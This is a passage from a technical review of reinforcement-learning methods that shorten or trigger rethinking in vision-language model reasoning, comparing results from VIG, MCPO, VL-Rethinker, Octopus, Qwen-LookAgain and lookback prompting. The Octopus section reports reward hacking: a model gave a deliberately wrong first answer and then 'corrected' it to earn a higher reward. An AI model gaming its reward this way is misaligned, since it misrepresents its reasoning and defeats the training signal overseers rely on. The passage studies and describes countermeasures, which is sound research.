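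In a staged experiment by Zhen and colleagues, cutting text after the answer was safer than cutting similar sentences within the reasoning. They first trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview with only the external penalty until 9% of its text followed the answer, and accuracy hardly changed. When they added the internal penalty, accuracy fell as similarity fell, with the largest loss on AIME, evidently because some sentences that resemble their neighbours are steps the model needs. An 8-billion-parameter model behaved in much the same way.

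This is good evidence that text-only models can drop the text that follows a correct answer. The same cut could be riskier in a VLM, where a second look at the diagram after the first answer might be the only check on a misread label. The method would also be hard to apply to the many visual benchmarks that ask for a letter or for "yes" or "no". Zhen and colleagues kept only training problems whose answers were numbers with at least two digits, because a program can easily mistake a stray digit for the answer.

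### Visual Information Gain step by step

Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *VIG*, use the image to decide which text is redundant. Their measure, Visual Information Gain, is the amount by which the image reduces the model's uncertainty about each token. The program computes it during GRPO training:

1. The model writes a reasoning chain and an answer as usual.
2. The program runs the finished text through the same model with the image and records the token entropy at every position in the chain.
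3. It removes the visual tokens and runs the same text through the model again.
4. At each position, it subtracts the entropy with the image from the entropy without it.
5. It averages these differences over the chain, limits the result to between −1 and 1, and adds it to the reward.

For a chain of *n* tokens, the reward is

$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+0.1\,R_{\mathrm{fmt}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(H_t^{\text{no image}}-H_t^{\text{image}}\big)$$

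The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second penalises missing format tags. In the triangle example, the "50" in "A is 50°" has a high gain, because without the diagram the angle could be almost anything. The "70" in "180 − 110 = 70" has almost no gain, because it follows from the text alone.

The reward has no length term, but padding lowers the average gain per token. Suppose a chain has 20 tokens with a gain of 0.5 and 20 with a gain of 0.05, for an average of 0.275. Adding 40 tokens of restatement with a gain of 0.02 lowers the average to about 0.15. Restating a reading has a low gain because the text already contains it, so the model can predict it without the image.

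However, forty tokens about a new but irrelevant detail elsewhere in the picture, with a gain of 0.4, would raise the average to 0.34. The reward doesn't test for relevance, so it could encourage remarks like the one about the door handle that Xu and colleagues found.

The gain also counts when the answer is wrong, unlike the dual penalty or the perception reward in Tian and colleagues' VAPO. If all eight rollouts are wrong but follow the format, the gain provides the whole training signal, and the model learns to prefer wrong answers that depend more on the image.

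### Results against plain GRPO and two length penalties

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 2,948 questions, and trained it on the same questions with plain GRPO, with L1's length target and with ThinkPrune's hard limit. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 2,249 |
| Plain GRPO | 62.9 | 1,975 |
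| L1 | 62.4 | 1,952 |
| ThinkPrune | 62.6 | 1,921 |
| Visual Information Gain | 64.9 | 1,524 |

GRPO without any penalty shortened the chains by 12%. L1 cut only another 24 tokens and ThinkPrune another 54, and both were slightly less accurate than GRPO alone. Comparing them only with the untrained model would have made the length penalties look responsible for improvements that mostly came from GRPO. Length penalties may still be useful for VLMs, since stricter settings might have shortened the chains more.

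The new reward shortened chains by 23% compared with GRPO and raised accuracy by 2.0 points. The 4-billion-parameter model improved more, with accuracy rising from 58.6% under GRPO to 62.2% under the new reward and length falling from 2,436 tokens to 1,427. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the lead over ThinkPrune was only 0.55 points, which Luo and colleagues do not treat as significant.

Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing more answers. The evaluation cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, which favours shorter chains, and 31.5% of responses reached that limit at the 8-billion-parameter scale. When the limit was 8,000 tokens, the accuracy differences between training methods narrowed, but the new reward still produced the most efficient chains.

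The savings also extended to two tests of perception, on which Luo and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter models:

| Training | RealWorldQA: accuracy | RealWorldQA: tokens | OCRBench: accuracy | OCRBench: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 784 | 77.7 | 587 |
| Plain GRPO | 68.1 | 635 | 77.3 | 483 |
| L1 | 67.2 | 1,116 | 76.0 | 779 |
| ThinkPrune | 68.1 | 453 | 77.5 | 367 |
| Visual Information Gain | 68.6 | 374 | 78.3 | 201 |

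The accuracy differences among the stronger methods are within the noise, but their chain lengths differ a lot. L1 made the chains longer than they were before training, possibly because a length target can encourage padding on easy questions.

### How much the image contributes to the effect

A reward that favours low entropy could shorten chains simply by making the model more certain. Luo and colleagues tested this with a second reward that used only the entropy with the image and left out the comparison. These averages cover five benchmarks, with the same number of training steps for each model:

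| Reward added to GRPO | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 1,751 |
| Certainty with the image | 68.2 | 1,441 |
| Visual Information Gain | 71.4 | 1,297 |

Rewarding certainty alone achieved about two thirds of the shortening, so most of the shortening does not require a measure of visual dependence. But rewarding certainty alone lowered accuracy, while the comparison with the missing image raised accuracy. This is the best evidence that the image-based part of the reward is useful.

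The researchers also split the questions by whether the untrained model could answer them without the image. Training with the new reward improved scores over GRPO by 2.8 points on questions that needed the image and by 1.5 points on those that did not. A larger gain on questions that needed the image is expected, but a reward for using the image should not by itself help with questions that can be answered from the text. Finishing more chains within the token limit could explain part of both gains.

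The result depends heavily on what replaces the image. When the second pass used a half-masked image instead of no image, accuracy was 63.0% and chains averaged 1,885 tokens, little better than plain GRPO. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which used another measure of visual dependence, found that partial masking worked better than removing the whole image. Its model averaged 57.5% when each image patch had a 50% chance of being blacked out and 56.4% when a grey canvas replaced the image.

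Removing the visual tokens also changes the positions of all the later text. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, warn that this can distort the measurement. Some of what Luo and colleagues measure may therefore be the model's reaction to an unusual input rather than the effect of losing visual information. Ye, Li and colleagues instead leave the visual tokens in place and block attention to them.

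### The green banana

The gain is never negative on average over images, but it can be negative for an individual token, contrary to what Luo and colleagues state. In information theory, learning one fact cannot increase uncertainty about another on average, but a particular fact can.

Suppose a model is describing a banana. Without the image, it gives "yellow" a probability of 97% and "green" 3%. The image shows a greenish banana, and with it the model gives "green" 60% and "yellow" 40%. The entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.67, so the gain is −0.54, even though the image has changed the most likely word from "yellow" to "green".

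These numbers are consistent with a positive average gain. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 1 for 95% of banana pictures and divides the probability as above for the other 5%, the overall probability of "green" is 3%, as assumed. The gain is +0.13 for an ordinary banana and −0.54 for a greenish one, which averages to +0.10.

Ye and colleagues raise the same objection in general form and recommend Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that GRPO uses for drift from its reference model. With *p* for the probabilities given the image and *q* for those without it, the divergence is

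$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It measures how far the probabilities move, not just how spread out they are, and it is never negative for any token. The table compares the two measures for three pictures, always starting from 97% "yellow" and 3% "green" without the image:

| Picture | Probabilities with the image | Entropy difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
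| Ripe banana | Yellow 100% | +0.13 | 0.03 |
| Greenish banana | Green 60%, yellow 40% | −0.54 | 1.44 |
| Plainly green banana | Green 97%, yellow 3% | 0 | 3.27 |

The entropy difference is highest for the ripe banana, where the image only confirms the model's guess, and zero for the plainly green one, where the image reverses it. In cases like these, the reward is higher for unsurprising observations than for those where the model most needed to look at the image.

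How often this matters depends on the task. Geometry diagrams rarely contradict a strong expectation, since nobody can guess an angle from the question alone. Luo and colleagues found negative values at fewer than 1% of the tokens in reasoning chains, most of them smaller than 0.05 in magnitude, and attributed them to an imperfect model, unfamiliar input and rounding. That count leaves out cases like the plainly green banana, which score zero. Benchmarks with altered or unusual pictures, such as HallusionBench, would be a harder test of the reward.

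### Dependence on the image is not truth about it

A token can depend on the image and still be false. In one example from Luo and colleagues, a model had to read an angle from a protractor. Every sentence in its chain depended on the image, but the model misread 40° as 50° and answered wrongly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a confident hallucination can score as high as a correct observation. Only the accuracy reward discourages such errors, and it is based on the answer as a whole. The triangle chain that swaps the angles at A and B would receive both the accuracy reward and a high gain.

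Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe 5,000 photographs and found that its words for objects that were present depended more on the image, on average, than its words for objects it had invented. This supports using dependence on the image as a weak sign of visual grounding, but because the difference is an average, high dependence does not guarantee that a particular statement is true.

### Needed algebra scores lowest

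A calculation that follows from earlier text gains almost nothing from the image, even if the answer depends on it. Luo and colleagues sorted about 70,000 sentences written by their trained 8-billion-parameter model and averaged the gain for each type:

| Type of sentence | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Refers to the image | 0.153 |
| Opening remark or self-check | 0.106 |
| Other | 0.088 |
| Algebra | 0.065 |

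Algebra scored below the opening remarks and self-checks that the method is supposed to remove. "So, let's see" had a gain of 0.14 in one chain, while "Divide both sides by 2", a necessary step in another, had a gain of 0.01. The average gain therefore does not separate useful text from filler. The accuracy reward protects the algebra, because a model that skips necessary calculations gets more answers wrong.

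A deletion test shows when low-gain text is expendable. Luo and colleagues removed half the sentences from finished chains and had the model answer from what was left, with the image still available:

| Sentences removed | Chains after plain GRPO | Chains after training on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest gain | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| Random | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Highest gain | 75.9 | 80.8 |

After plain GRPO, removing the low-gain half of the sentences left accuracy slightly above the 79.2% for complete chains. After training on the gain, the low-gain half was the most important, because much of the padding was gone and the necessary calculations remained. The low-gain sentences were also somewhat longer, so removing them cut more text. High-gain sentences may look less important than they are because the model could reread the same values from the image, though removing the image as well lowered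 accuracy by only 1.67 points.

The gain thus indicates redundancy reasonably well in a padded chain but poorly in one that is already concise, yet the reward pushes in the same direction in both cases. This may be why the method did not score highest on MathVision, the hardest of the six benchmarks, where it scored 32.2 and ThinkPrune scored 32.6. Luo and colleagues suggest that hard problems have less redundancy to remove and that some useful exploration was lost. However, the gap is within the noise.

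### Changing the credit instead of the reward

A method can favour text that depends on the image without rewarding that dependence directly. Huang and colleagues measure each token's dependence with KL divergence and let GRPO update only the 40% of tokens with the highest values. They also slightly strengthen the update for rollouts with higher average dependence. Ye and colleagues instead scale every token's advantage, reducing it where dependence is low and increasing it where dependence is high.

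The difference matters most for wrong answers. If a model misreads a protractor and answers wrongly, Visual Information Gain adds a bonus to the reward for that response. The two reweighting methods concentrate the penalty on tokens that depended on the image, which are likely to include the misreading. In a right answer, they do not penalise algebra, but they give it less credit or none.

Huang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which tokens to update in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using eight benchmarks. Updating the 40% of tokens most dependent on the image gave a score of 57.1%, compared with 55.7% for the 40% with the highest entropy, 54.8% for a random 40%, and 55.0% for updating all tokens with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Visual dependence was a better guide than entropy here, partly because a clearly seen label has low entropy, so selecting by entropy can miss it. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning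 via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) combines visual dependence with entropy.

These methods aim to improve accuracy rather than shorten chains, so they do not replace a redundancy penalty. They may still correct a weakness in ordinary training, which does not always keep increasing the model's dependence on the image. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO did not increase this dependence compared with the base model. Ye and colleagues found that it rose during training, but with DAPO it stopped rising in the late stages.

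### MCPO learns from pairs of chains

Yang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, remove image-independent steps before training instead of scoring rollouts during it. They collected 905 chains with right answers from the base model, on science questions and on pictures of simple geometric objects, and used 860 for training. A program splits each chain into steps, usually at blank lines, and scores a step *S* by how much more likely the image makes its words:

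$$s(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\Big(\ln \pi(x_t\mid\text{image})-\ln \pi(x_t\mid\text{no image})\Big)$$

Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier text. For the greenish banana, writing "green" scores ln(0.60/0.03), or +3.0, and writing "yellow" scores −0.9. This avoids the problem with the entropy difference because the score is for the word the model actually wrote. The average score over the words it might write equals the KL divergence.

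The program replaces low-scoring steps with a skip marker. The threshold depends on the mean score in the chain, μ, and the standard deviation, *s*:

$$\tau=\mu+\beta s,\qquad \beta=-1+1.2\,\frac{s}{|\mu|}$$

With a mean of 0.4, the threshold is 0.32 if the standard deviation is 0.2 and 0.48 if it is 0.4. In the second case, the program would remove even a step of average dependence on the image. Because the threshold is relative, the program may remove a necessary calculation from any chain that also contains readings from the picture. The procedure starts from chains with right answers but doesn't check whether the shortened chains still lead to those answers. The deletion test on GRPO chains suggests that such cuts are fairly safe while a chain is still padded.

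Training has two stages. The model first learns to reproduce the shortened chains by supervised fine-tuning. It then learns from preference pairs, in which the shortened chain is the preferred version and the original is the rejected one. The loss has one term computed with the image and another without it:

$$L=L_{\text{image}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{no image}}$$

Yang and colleagues want to prevent "visual laziness", in which a model with shortened chains neglects the image. They give the image term a steeper form so that the shortened chain's probability should grow faster when the image is present. But the no-image term also trains the model to prefer that chain when the image is absent, which seems to work against their aim.

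The method greatly shortened the chains of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with little change in accuracy:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 72.2 | 71.4 | 1,188 | 362 |
| ScienceQA | 50.3 | 49.9 | 553 | 230 |
| MMMU | 53.1 | 53.3 | 2,906 | 1,153 |
| MMStar | 62.7 | 62.3 | 949 | 545 |

These figures are not comparable with those for Visual Information Gain. Luo and colleagues measured 60.9% in 1,955 tokens for the same untrained model on MMMU, so the evaluation set-ups must differ considerably.

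Most of the shortening came from fine-tuning on the shortened chains, which alone reduced MathVista responses to 554 tokens with 71.9% accuracy. Preference training with α = 0.1 then reduced them to 363 tokens with 71.8% accuracy. On ScienceQA, preference training removed another 108 tokens but lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 49.5%.

The no-image term is the method's most distinctive defence against visual laziness, but it did not visibly improve accuracy and shortened responses only slightly. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks is 59.3% without the term (α = 0) and 59.2% at the recommended value of 0.05. Average length is 595 tokens without the term and 572 with it.

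The stable averages also mask opposite changes at different difficulty levels. With the recommended setting, accuracy on medium MMMU questions fell from 53.2% to 49.0%, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 40.6% to 49.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain on hard questions to a reduction in harmful overthinking. The loss on medium questions suggests that the shorter chains also omit steps that some problems need.

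Yang and colleagues credit their overall results partly to fewer visual hallucinations, but they measured only accuracy, length and speed, none of which shows whether a reasoning chain describes the image correctly. Testing the claim would require checking the statements in the shortened chains against the images, or changing a detail in each image and seeing whether the chain changes to match.

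## Triggers that make a model rethink or look again

Length and redundancy penalties remove text, much of which comes after the model has found its answer. Some researchers instead add a rethinking trigger at that point. The trigger is text or a special token meant to make the model review its reasoning or look at the image again. They add it because VLMs trained by reinforcement learning alone seldom recheck their first answer, so a misread label goes uncorrected.

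The two approaches are compatible. In the triangle example, training should remove a third statement that 180 − 110 = 70 but keep a second look that corrects a label from 60° to 50°. It is hard to teach a model the useful check without also teaching it the useless one.

### Forced rethinking in VL-Rethinker

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to question its answers by adding a second training stage, forced rethinking, which works as follows:

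1. The prompt tells the model to question, verify and correct its reasoning, using phrases such as "Wait a moment". The model writes eight responses to each question.
2. To a fraction of these responses, the program appends one of three triggers: "Wait, let's double check" for verification, "Wait, there might be a mistake" for correction, or "Wait, does it seem right?" for questioning.
3. The model continues from the trigger to a new final answer.
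4. The program discards continuations that end in a wrong answer and keeps at most two correct ones per question.
5. An extra supervised loss, added to the reinforcement learning objective, makes the kept sequences more likely.

The program adds trigger phrases to only some responses because the model would not have written them, and too much of this text could disrupt training. After training, the model can write such phrases without the program. The model is still learning by imitation, but it mostly copies its own successful text instead of a teacher's.

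The first training stage addresses a different problem, the groups of rollouts that give GRPO no training signal. Selective Sample Replay stores recent rollouts with non-zero advantages and uses them to fill the gaps in later batches, favouring those with the largest advantages. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter model separate the two effects:

| Training | MathVision | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro | EMMA |
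|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 26.0 | 70.9 | 51.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 |
| With replay | 29.8 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 29.5 |
| With replay and forced rethinking | 32.3 | 74.9 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 29.7 |

Replay added 2.5 points on average, and forced rethinking added another 1.4. Most of the gain from forced rethinking came from MathVision and MathVista. The gain on EMMA, a benchmark of reasoning that combines text and images, was a negligible 0.2 points.

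### Better rethinking or better first answers

Wang and colleagues also tested triggers without the second training stage, by making the model trained with replay rethink every answer at test time. Its MathVision score rose by 2.49% in relative terms (about 0.7 points), compared with 8.46% (about 2.5 points) for the model trained with forced rethinking. Without that training, forced rethinking sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

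Training was clearly more effective than adding triggers at test time, but that doesn't prove the model became better at rethinking, because the second stage may also have improved its first answers. Comparing the trained model's accuracy before and after each rethink would separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues reported only final accuracy.

They found that the trained model rethought much more often on some benchmarks than on others, and they interpret this as a sign that it had learned when rethinking is useful. The variation shows that the behaviour is not automatic, but the rate could depend on the subject or format of a question. The evidence would be stronger if the model rethought more often when its first answer was wrong.

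*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) independently tested VL-Rethinker-7B on 754 geometry questions and found that the model had little ability to check its answers. Its most likely response was right 60.1% of the time. When it wrote four responses and chose the one it judged best, accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 61.9% for a majority vote. Withholding the diagram while the model judged its responses changed accuracy by 0.1 points, or about one question, so the diagram contributed almost nothing to the check.

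Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify responses that contained backtracking or verification, and concluded that these "aha moments" bring no measurable gain. The result for VL-Rethinker is less clear. Under majority voting, its responses with such a moment were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% overall, but the two groups contain different questions, so the gap is not evidence that the checks helped.

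### How the filter can teach needless checks

Forced rethinking keeps every continuation that ends correctly, up to the limit of two, whether or not the first answer was already right. Suppose the program adds a trigger to ten rollouts for the triangle question, of which six first answers are right:

| First answer | Answer after the trigger | Rollouts | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 | Yes |
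| Right | Wrong | 1 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | No |

Six continuations pass, but only one contains a correction. If the program picks two of the six at random, there is a two-in-three chance that both only confirm a right answer. In that case, the supervised loss trains the model to follow a right answer with "Wait, let's double check" and a restatement, which is the redundant reasoning that other methods try to remove.

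The imbalance can be much worse in a stronger model. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) appended "Wait" to the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. This changed 0.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 79.8% to 79.9%. At those rates, about one in 266 continuations that passed the filter would contain a correction. Appending "Alternatively" corrected no answers and made 0.3% wrong.

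With harder questions, a larger share of the passing continuations contain a correction. If only two of ten first answers are right and rethinking fixes one of the other eight, one of the three passing continuations contains a correction. Wang and colleagues did not report this share for their training data, so the size of the problem in VL-Rethinker is unknown.

Some confirmations are probably useful, because if "wait" always preceded a changed answer in training, the model could learn to abandon right answers. But the model also needs to learn when to stop without checking, and neither the filter nor the accuracy reward encourages this. A simple test would be to train a second copy of the model on data with most of the confirmations removed, then compare the accuracy and length of the two models' responses.

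Text-only studies suggest that the concern is realistic. In *First Try Matters* (2025), over 90% of reflections by eight reasoning models left the answer unchanged, and the models reflected more on easier problems. *FoE* (2026) found that when models revisited errors during their first complete solution, 67.1% of the attempts were real corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. After that solution, most attempts were fake corrections or refusals to correct. VL-Rethinker's triggers also come after a complete response, when real corrections may be rarest.

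A VLM can still learn to reflect selectively. *OPD-Aha* (2026) tracked a model trained with token-level targets on its own responses. Early in training, reflection words became more likely at every position. Later, the increase faded at most positions but remained strong just before the model reflected. *OPD-Aha* interprets this as the model recognising a conflict between its explanation and the image. The targets vary with the position in the reasoning chain, unlike VL-Rethinker's filter, which depends only on the final answer.

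### Octopus builds corrections from separate attempts

Ding and colleagues address the shortage of corrections directly. Even when a prompt encouraged self-correction during reinforcement learning, fewer than 1% of rollouts turned a wrong answer into a right one. Their method, Octopus, assembles more of these examples from rollouts the model has already written:

1. A cold start on 10,000 examples teaches the model to write a full solution, a special marker and then a second full solution. A larger model, which is given the correct answer, writes the second solutions for these examples.
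2. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight such responses per question.
3. The program pairs every first solution with every second solution, which makes 64 combinations, including the eight originals.
4. It keeps the originals and adds eight more, aiming for equal numbers of right and wrong endings. To add right endings, it uses wrong-to-right pairs first, and right-to-right pairs only when those run out.

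If five of the eight responses are right both times and three are wrong both times, none contains a correction. Pairing each of the three wrong first solutions with each of the five right second ones creates 15 corrections. The program adds three of these and five responses that end with a wrong answer. The final group of 16 has eight responses that end with a right answer, of which three are corrections and five are confirmations.

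The two halves of an assembled correction come from different responses, so the second is a fresh attempt and need not identify the mistake in the first. Training on such corrections may teach the model to solve the problem again more than to find its own errors, although in one example it did notice that it had missed a year in a chart.

Rewarding corrections more than confirmations gave the model an incentive to answer wrongly at first. The reward was 1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, 0.75 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Without the assembled pairs, the model began to exploit this reward after about 200 steps by producing pseudo-reasoning. In one case it correctly worked out that a line was 10 units long and that the answer was B, but gave D as its first answer and then "corrected" it to B for the full reward.

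To prevent this, Ding and colleagues first trained only the second solution and kept the first close to that of a reference model. In a later stage they also trained the first solution, but only when both solutions were right or both were wrong. A wrong first answer therefore never gets credit for a later correction.

These are average scores over seven benchmarks for models based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with the GRPO variant GSPO as the baseline:

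| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| GSPO with 16 rollouts | 70.7 |
| Octopus without added pairs | 67.4 |
| Octopus with random pairs | 68.6 |
| Octopus | 71.7 |

The difference between random and selected pairs shows that the choice of examples matters, not just their number. Octopus also took 28% less time per training step than GSPO with 16 rollouts, because it generates only eight.

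Octopus only partly solves the problem of needless checks. It supplies more corrections and penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one, but in the example above, most responses that end correctly were already correct the first time. The prompt allows the model to stop after one solution, yet Ding and colleagues describe it as naturally writing two. Two right answers in a row earn 0.75, and the reward doesn't favour leaving out the second.

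Even with a second solution, Octopus's responses were about as long as GSPO's. On MathVista, Octopus averaged 1,063 tokens and scored 82.1%, compared with 1,041 tokens and 81.0% for GSPO. Each of the two solutions must therefore be much shorter than a GSPO response. Skipping the second solution on easy questions might save a large share of those tokens, but Ding and colleagues did not test a version trained to do so.

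### Why a prompt to look again may not work

A trigger can make a model write about the image without using it. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recompute or Reuse?* with 800 pairs of similar images that call for different answers to the same question. After a VLM reasoned about one image, the researchers swapped in the other image and told the model to reflect. They used only pairs where the model could answer correctly for each image alone.

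The models often reused their old reasoning, and it was mainly the observations and deductions written there that kept them from updating correctly. Across 16 VLMs, deleting these from the old chain raised the rate of correct updates by 43.8 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting the stated answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred.

Fan and colleagues then blocked attention to the old chain while the model worked out a new answer. In five Qwen models, correct updates rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, and repeats of the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. Changing only the prompt gave no reliable gain. Blocking the chain is only a partial remedy, since about half of the abandoned old answers were replaced by responses that matched neither image.

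Images don't normally change during a conversation, so the test exaggerates the conflict. But a model that has misread a label faces a similar conflict between the value in its text and the one in the picture. *Reflect-R1* (2026) gives long-video examples in which a model that reflected without new visual evidence either repeated a wrong answer or abandoned a right one.

### Qwen-LookAgain puts the image back into the context

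In *Qwen Look Again*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, on 500 photographs, text prompts to look again neither raised attention to the image nor reduced hallucinations. They therefore counter visual forgetting by inserting the image's visual tokens again whenever their model, Qwen-LookAgain, begins a reflection.

The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reflect, using 2,000 examples with one reflection each. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for the right answer, the required format and a balance between the number and length of reflections:

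$$R_{\mathrm{balance}}=1-\frac{\left|\,L/N-\lambda\,\right|}{\lambda}$$

Here *N* is the number of reflections, *L* is their total length in tokens and λ is the ideal average length, set to 100. One reflection of 100 tokens earns 1, and one of 40 tokens earns 0.4.

This reward depends only on the average length of the reflections, so it does not do what Chu and colleagues intend, which is to allow long reflections when there are few and limit their length when there are many. Ten reflections of 100 tokens earn the same full reward as one. A model can also reach the ideal average of 100 tokens by combining a 200-token reflection with an empty one. Some reflections did become empty during training, which the researchers describe as an emerging awareness of the need to look again. A simpler explanation is that empty reflections helped the model reach the ideal average.

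The trained model then wrote responses to 40,000 questions, and other models and human checkers corrected the responses. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the corrected responses to produce two versions of the final model. One version copies all the visual tokens to the start of each reflection, while the other copies only the half that received the most attention from the text so far.

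In the earlier example of a 400-token image followed by 1,500 tokens of reasoning, a full copy would raise the image's share of the context from 20% to 33%. Chu and colleagues present a proof that this increases attention to the image, but it assumes that every token contributes about equally. The results are better evidence:

| Version | MMMU | MMStar | False objects | Seconds per MMMU question |
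|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6 | 63.9 | 9.4% | 8.7 |
| Reflection in text only | 58.8 | 64.2 | 8.7% | 17.5 |
| Half the visual tokens copied | 59.1 | 64.6 | 5.6% | 18.3 |
| All visual tokens copied | 60.3 | 65.9 | 3.7% | 22.3 |

The column for false objects gives the share of objects mentioned in image descriptions that were not in the image. Copying the image produced almost all of the improvement, while most of the extra time was spent writing longer text. Text-only reflection doubled the time and changed accuracy by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. This is good evidence that copying the image matters more than the written reflection, at least for this model.

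Copying visual tokens makes the output much longer for a small gain in accuracy. On MMMU, copying all of them raised accuracy by 1.7 points, or about 15 more right answers out of 900, but increased average output from 268.5 tokens to 1,811.4. Copying only a quarter of them lowered accuracy to 55.6%, so partial copying can be worse than none. The reduction in false objects is larger, but Chu and colleagues measured it only in the model's conclusions, not in its reasoning.

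A model may also be able to restore its attention to the image without having visual tokens reinserted. In *Look-Back*, Yang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide for itself when to refocus on the image, without additional image input, and report better perception and reasoning on several benchmarks.

### Uncertainty-guided lookback

Qwen-LookAgain's training examples all contain a reflection, so they do little to teach the model to skip one. *When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) instead prompts a model to look back only when its wording suggests uncertainty. This method needs no training. It detects phrases, whereas the uncertainty-based branching in *ARES* measures entropy as the model writes.

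The phrases come from an analysis of finished chains. For each step, the researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds the text predictable. They did this with the real image, with random noise in its place and with no image, and calculated two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{content}}=P_{\text{real}}-P_{\text{noise}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{presence}}=P_{\text{noise}}-P_{\text{none}}$$

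A strongly negative content difference means the real image made the step much easier to predict. In correct answers, 23 lookback templates, such as "Looking back at the image", came from such sentences. A large presence difference with a small content difference means the model reacted to having an image but not to what the image showed. Most of a list of 55 pause phrases, including "wait, let me" and "I should verify", came from these steps.

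While the model writes, a program checks the latest 50 tokens for a pause phrase. If it finds one, it inserts a random lookback template and the model continues from there. The program waits at least 50 tokens between insertions, makes no more than five per chain and stops once the model begins its final answer. The results on MMMU were:

| Qwen3-VL Thinking | Accuracy before | Accuracy with lookback | Tokens used, compared with before |
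|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 67.0 | 69.7 | 57% |
| 8B | 70.3 | 73.0 | 62% |
| 32B | 75.3 | 81.7 | 66% |

Accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 5.2 points on five other benchmarks. These gains are more convincing than those on MMMU, because the phrases came from 200 MMMU questions. *When to Think and When to Look* describes these questions as separate from the 897 in the main evaluation, but the set has only 900, so nearly all of the 200 must appear in both. The overlap probably had little effect, because the phrases are so general.

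The token savings are harder to accept. In a speed test with the 8-billion-parameter model, lookback reduced the average chain from 12,400 to 8,610 tokens but increased the time per question from 28.4 to 29.8 seconds. At the reported speed of about 43 tokens per second, the model could generate only about 1,240 and 1,290 tokens in those times. Either the times or the token counts must be wrong, and if the times are right, lookback saved no tokens.

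A text prompt helped here, although Chu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues found such prompts ineffective. One possible reason is timing, since lookback acts before the model has settled on an answer. Another may be wording, since a model can go straight to a verdict after "Wait, let's double check", whereas some templates end in "I see", which makes the model continue with a description of the image. Bi and colleagues did not compare these explanations.

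Lookback can also make correct answers wrong, as it did for 2% to 4% of the questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without reasoning. In one case, the model correctly attributed the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo, then looked again and changed its answer to Caravaggio after noting the dramatic shadows. In another, it miscounted the ropes of a pulley and repeated the mistake each time it looked back.

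### Fixed and conditional triggers

Whether to trigger rethinking on every question depends on how often it fixes and spoils answers. If the model's accuracy is *p*, and rethinking fixes a share *f* of wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of right ones, always rethinking changes accuracy by

$$(1-p)f-ps$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80%, and rethinking fixes 10% of wrong answers but spoils 4% of right ones. Rethinking every answer would lower accuracy by 1.2 points, because there are four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. A trigger that selects 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones would raise accuracy by about 0.6 points and run on only 28% of questions. Selective triggering matters more as the model's accuracy rises.

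The most direct comparison comes from *When to Think and When to Look*, which tested lookbacks at fixed intervals in two models with 4 billion parameters:

| Lookback | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.8 |
| After every sentence | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| Every 2 sentences | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| Every 3 sentences | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| Every 4 sentences | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| Every 5 sentences | 57.7 | 56.9 |
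| After a pause phrase | 61.6 | 59.2 |

Frequent lookbacks at fixed intervals clearly hurt performance, probably because they interrupt the reasoning. The advantage of the conditional trigger over a well-spaced fixed one is less certain. Bi and colleagues describe the conditional trigger as better for both models, but it scored 2.5 points higher for Qwen3-VL and 1.2 points lower for InternVL3.5. The comparison may also rest on few questions, because the Qwen3-VL scores of 59.3 and 61.6 match those for Design, one of 30 MMMU subjects, and not the overall scores of 67.0 and 69.7.

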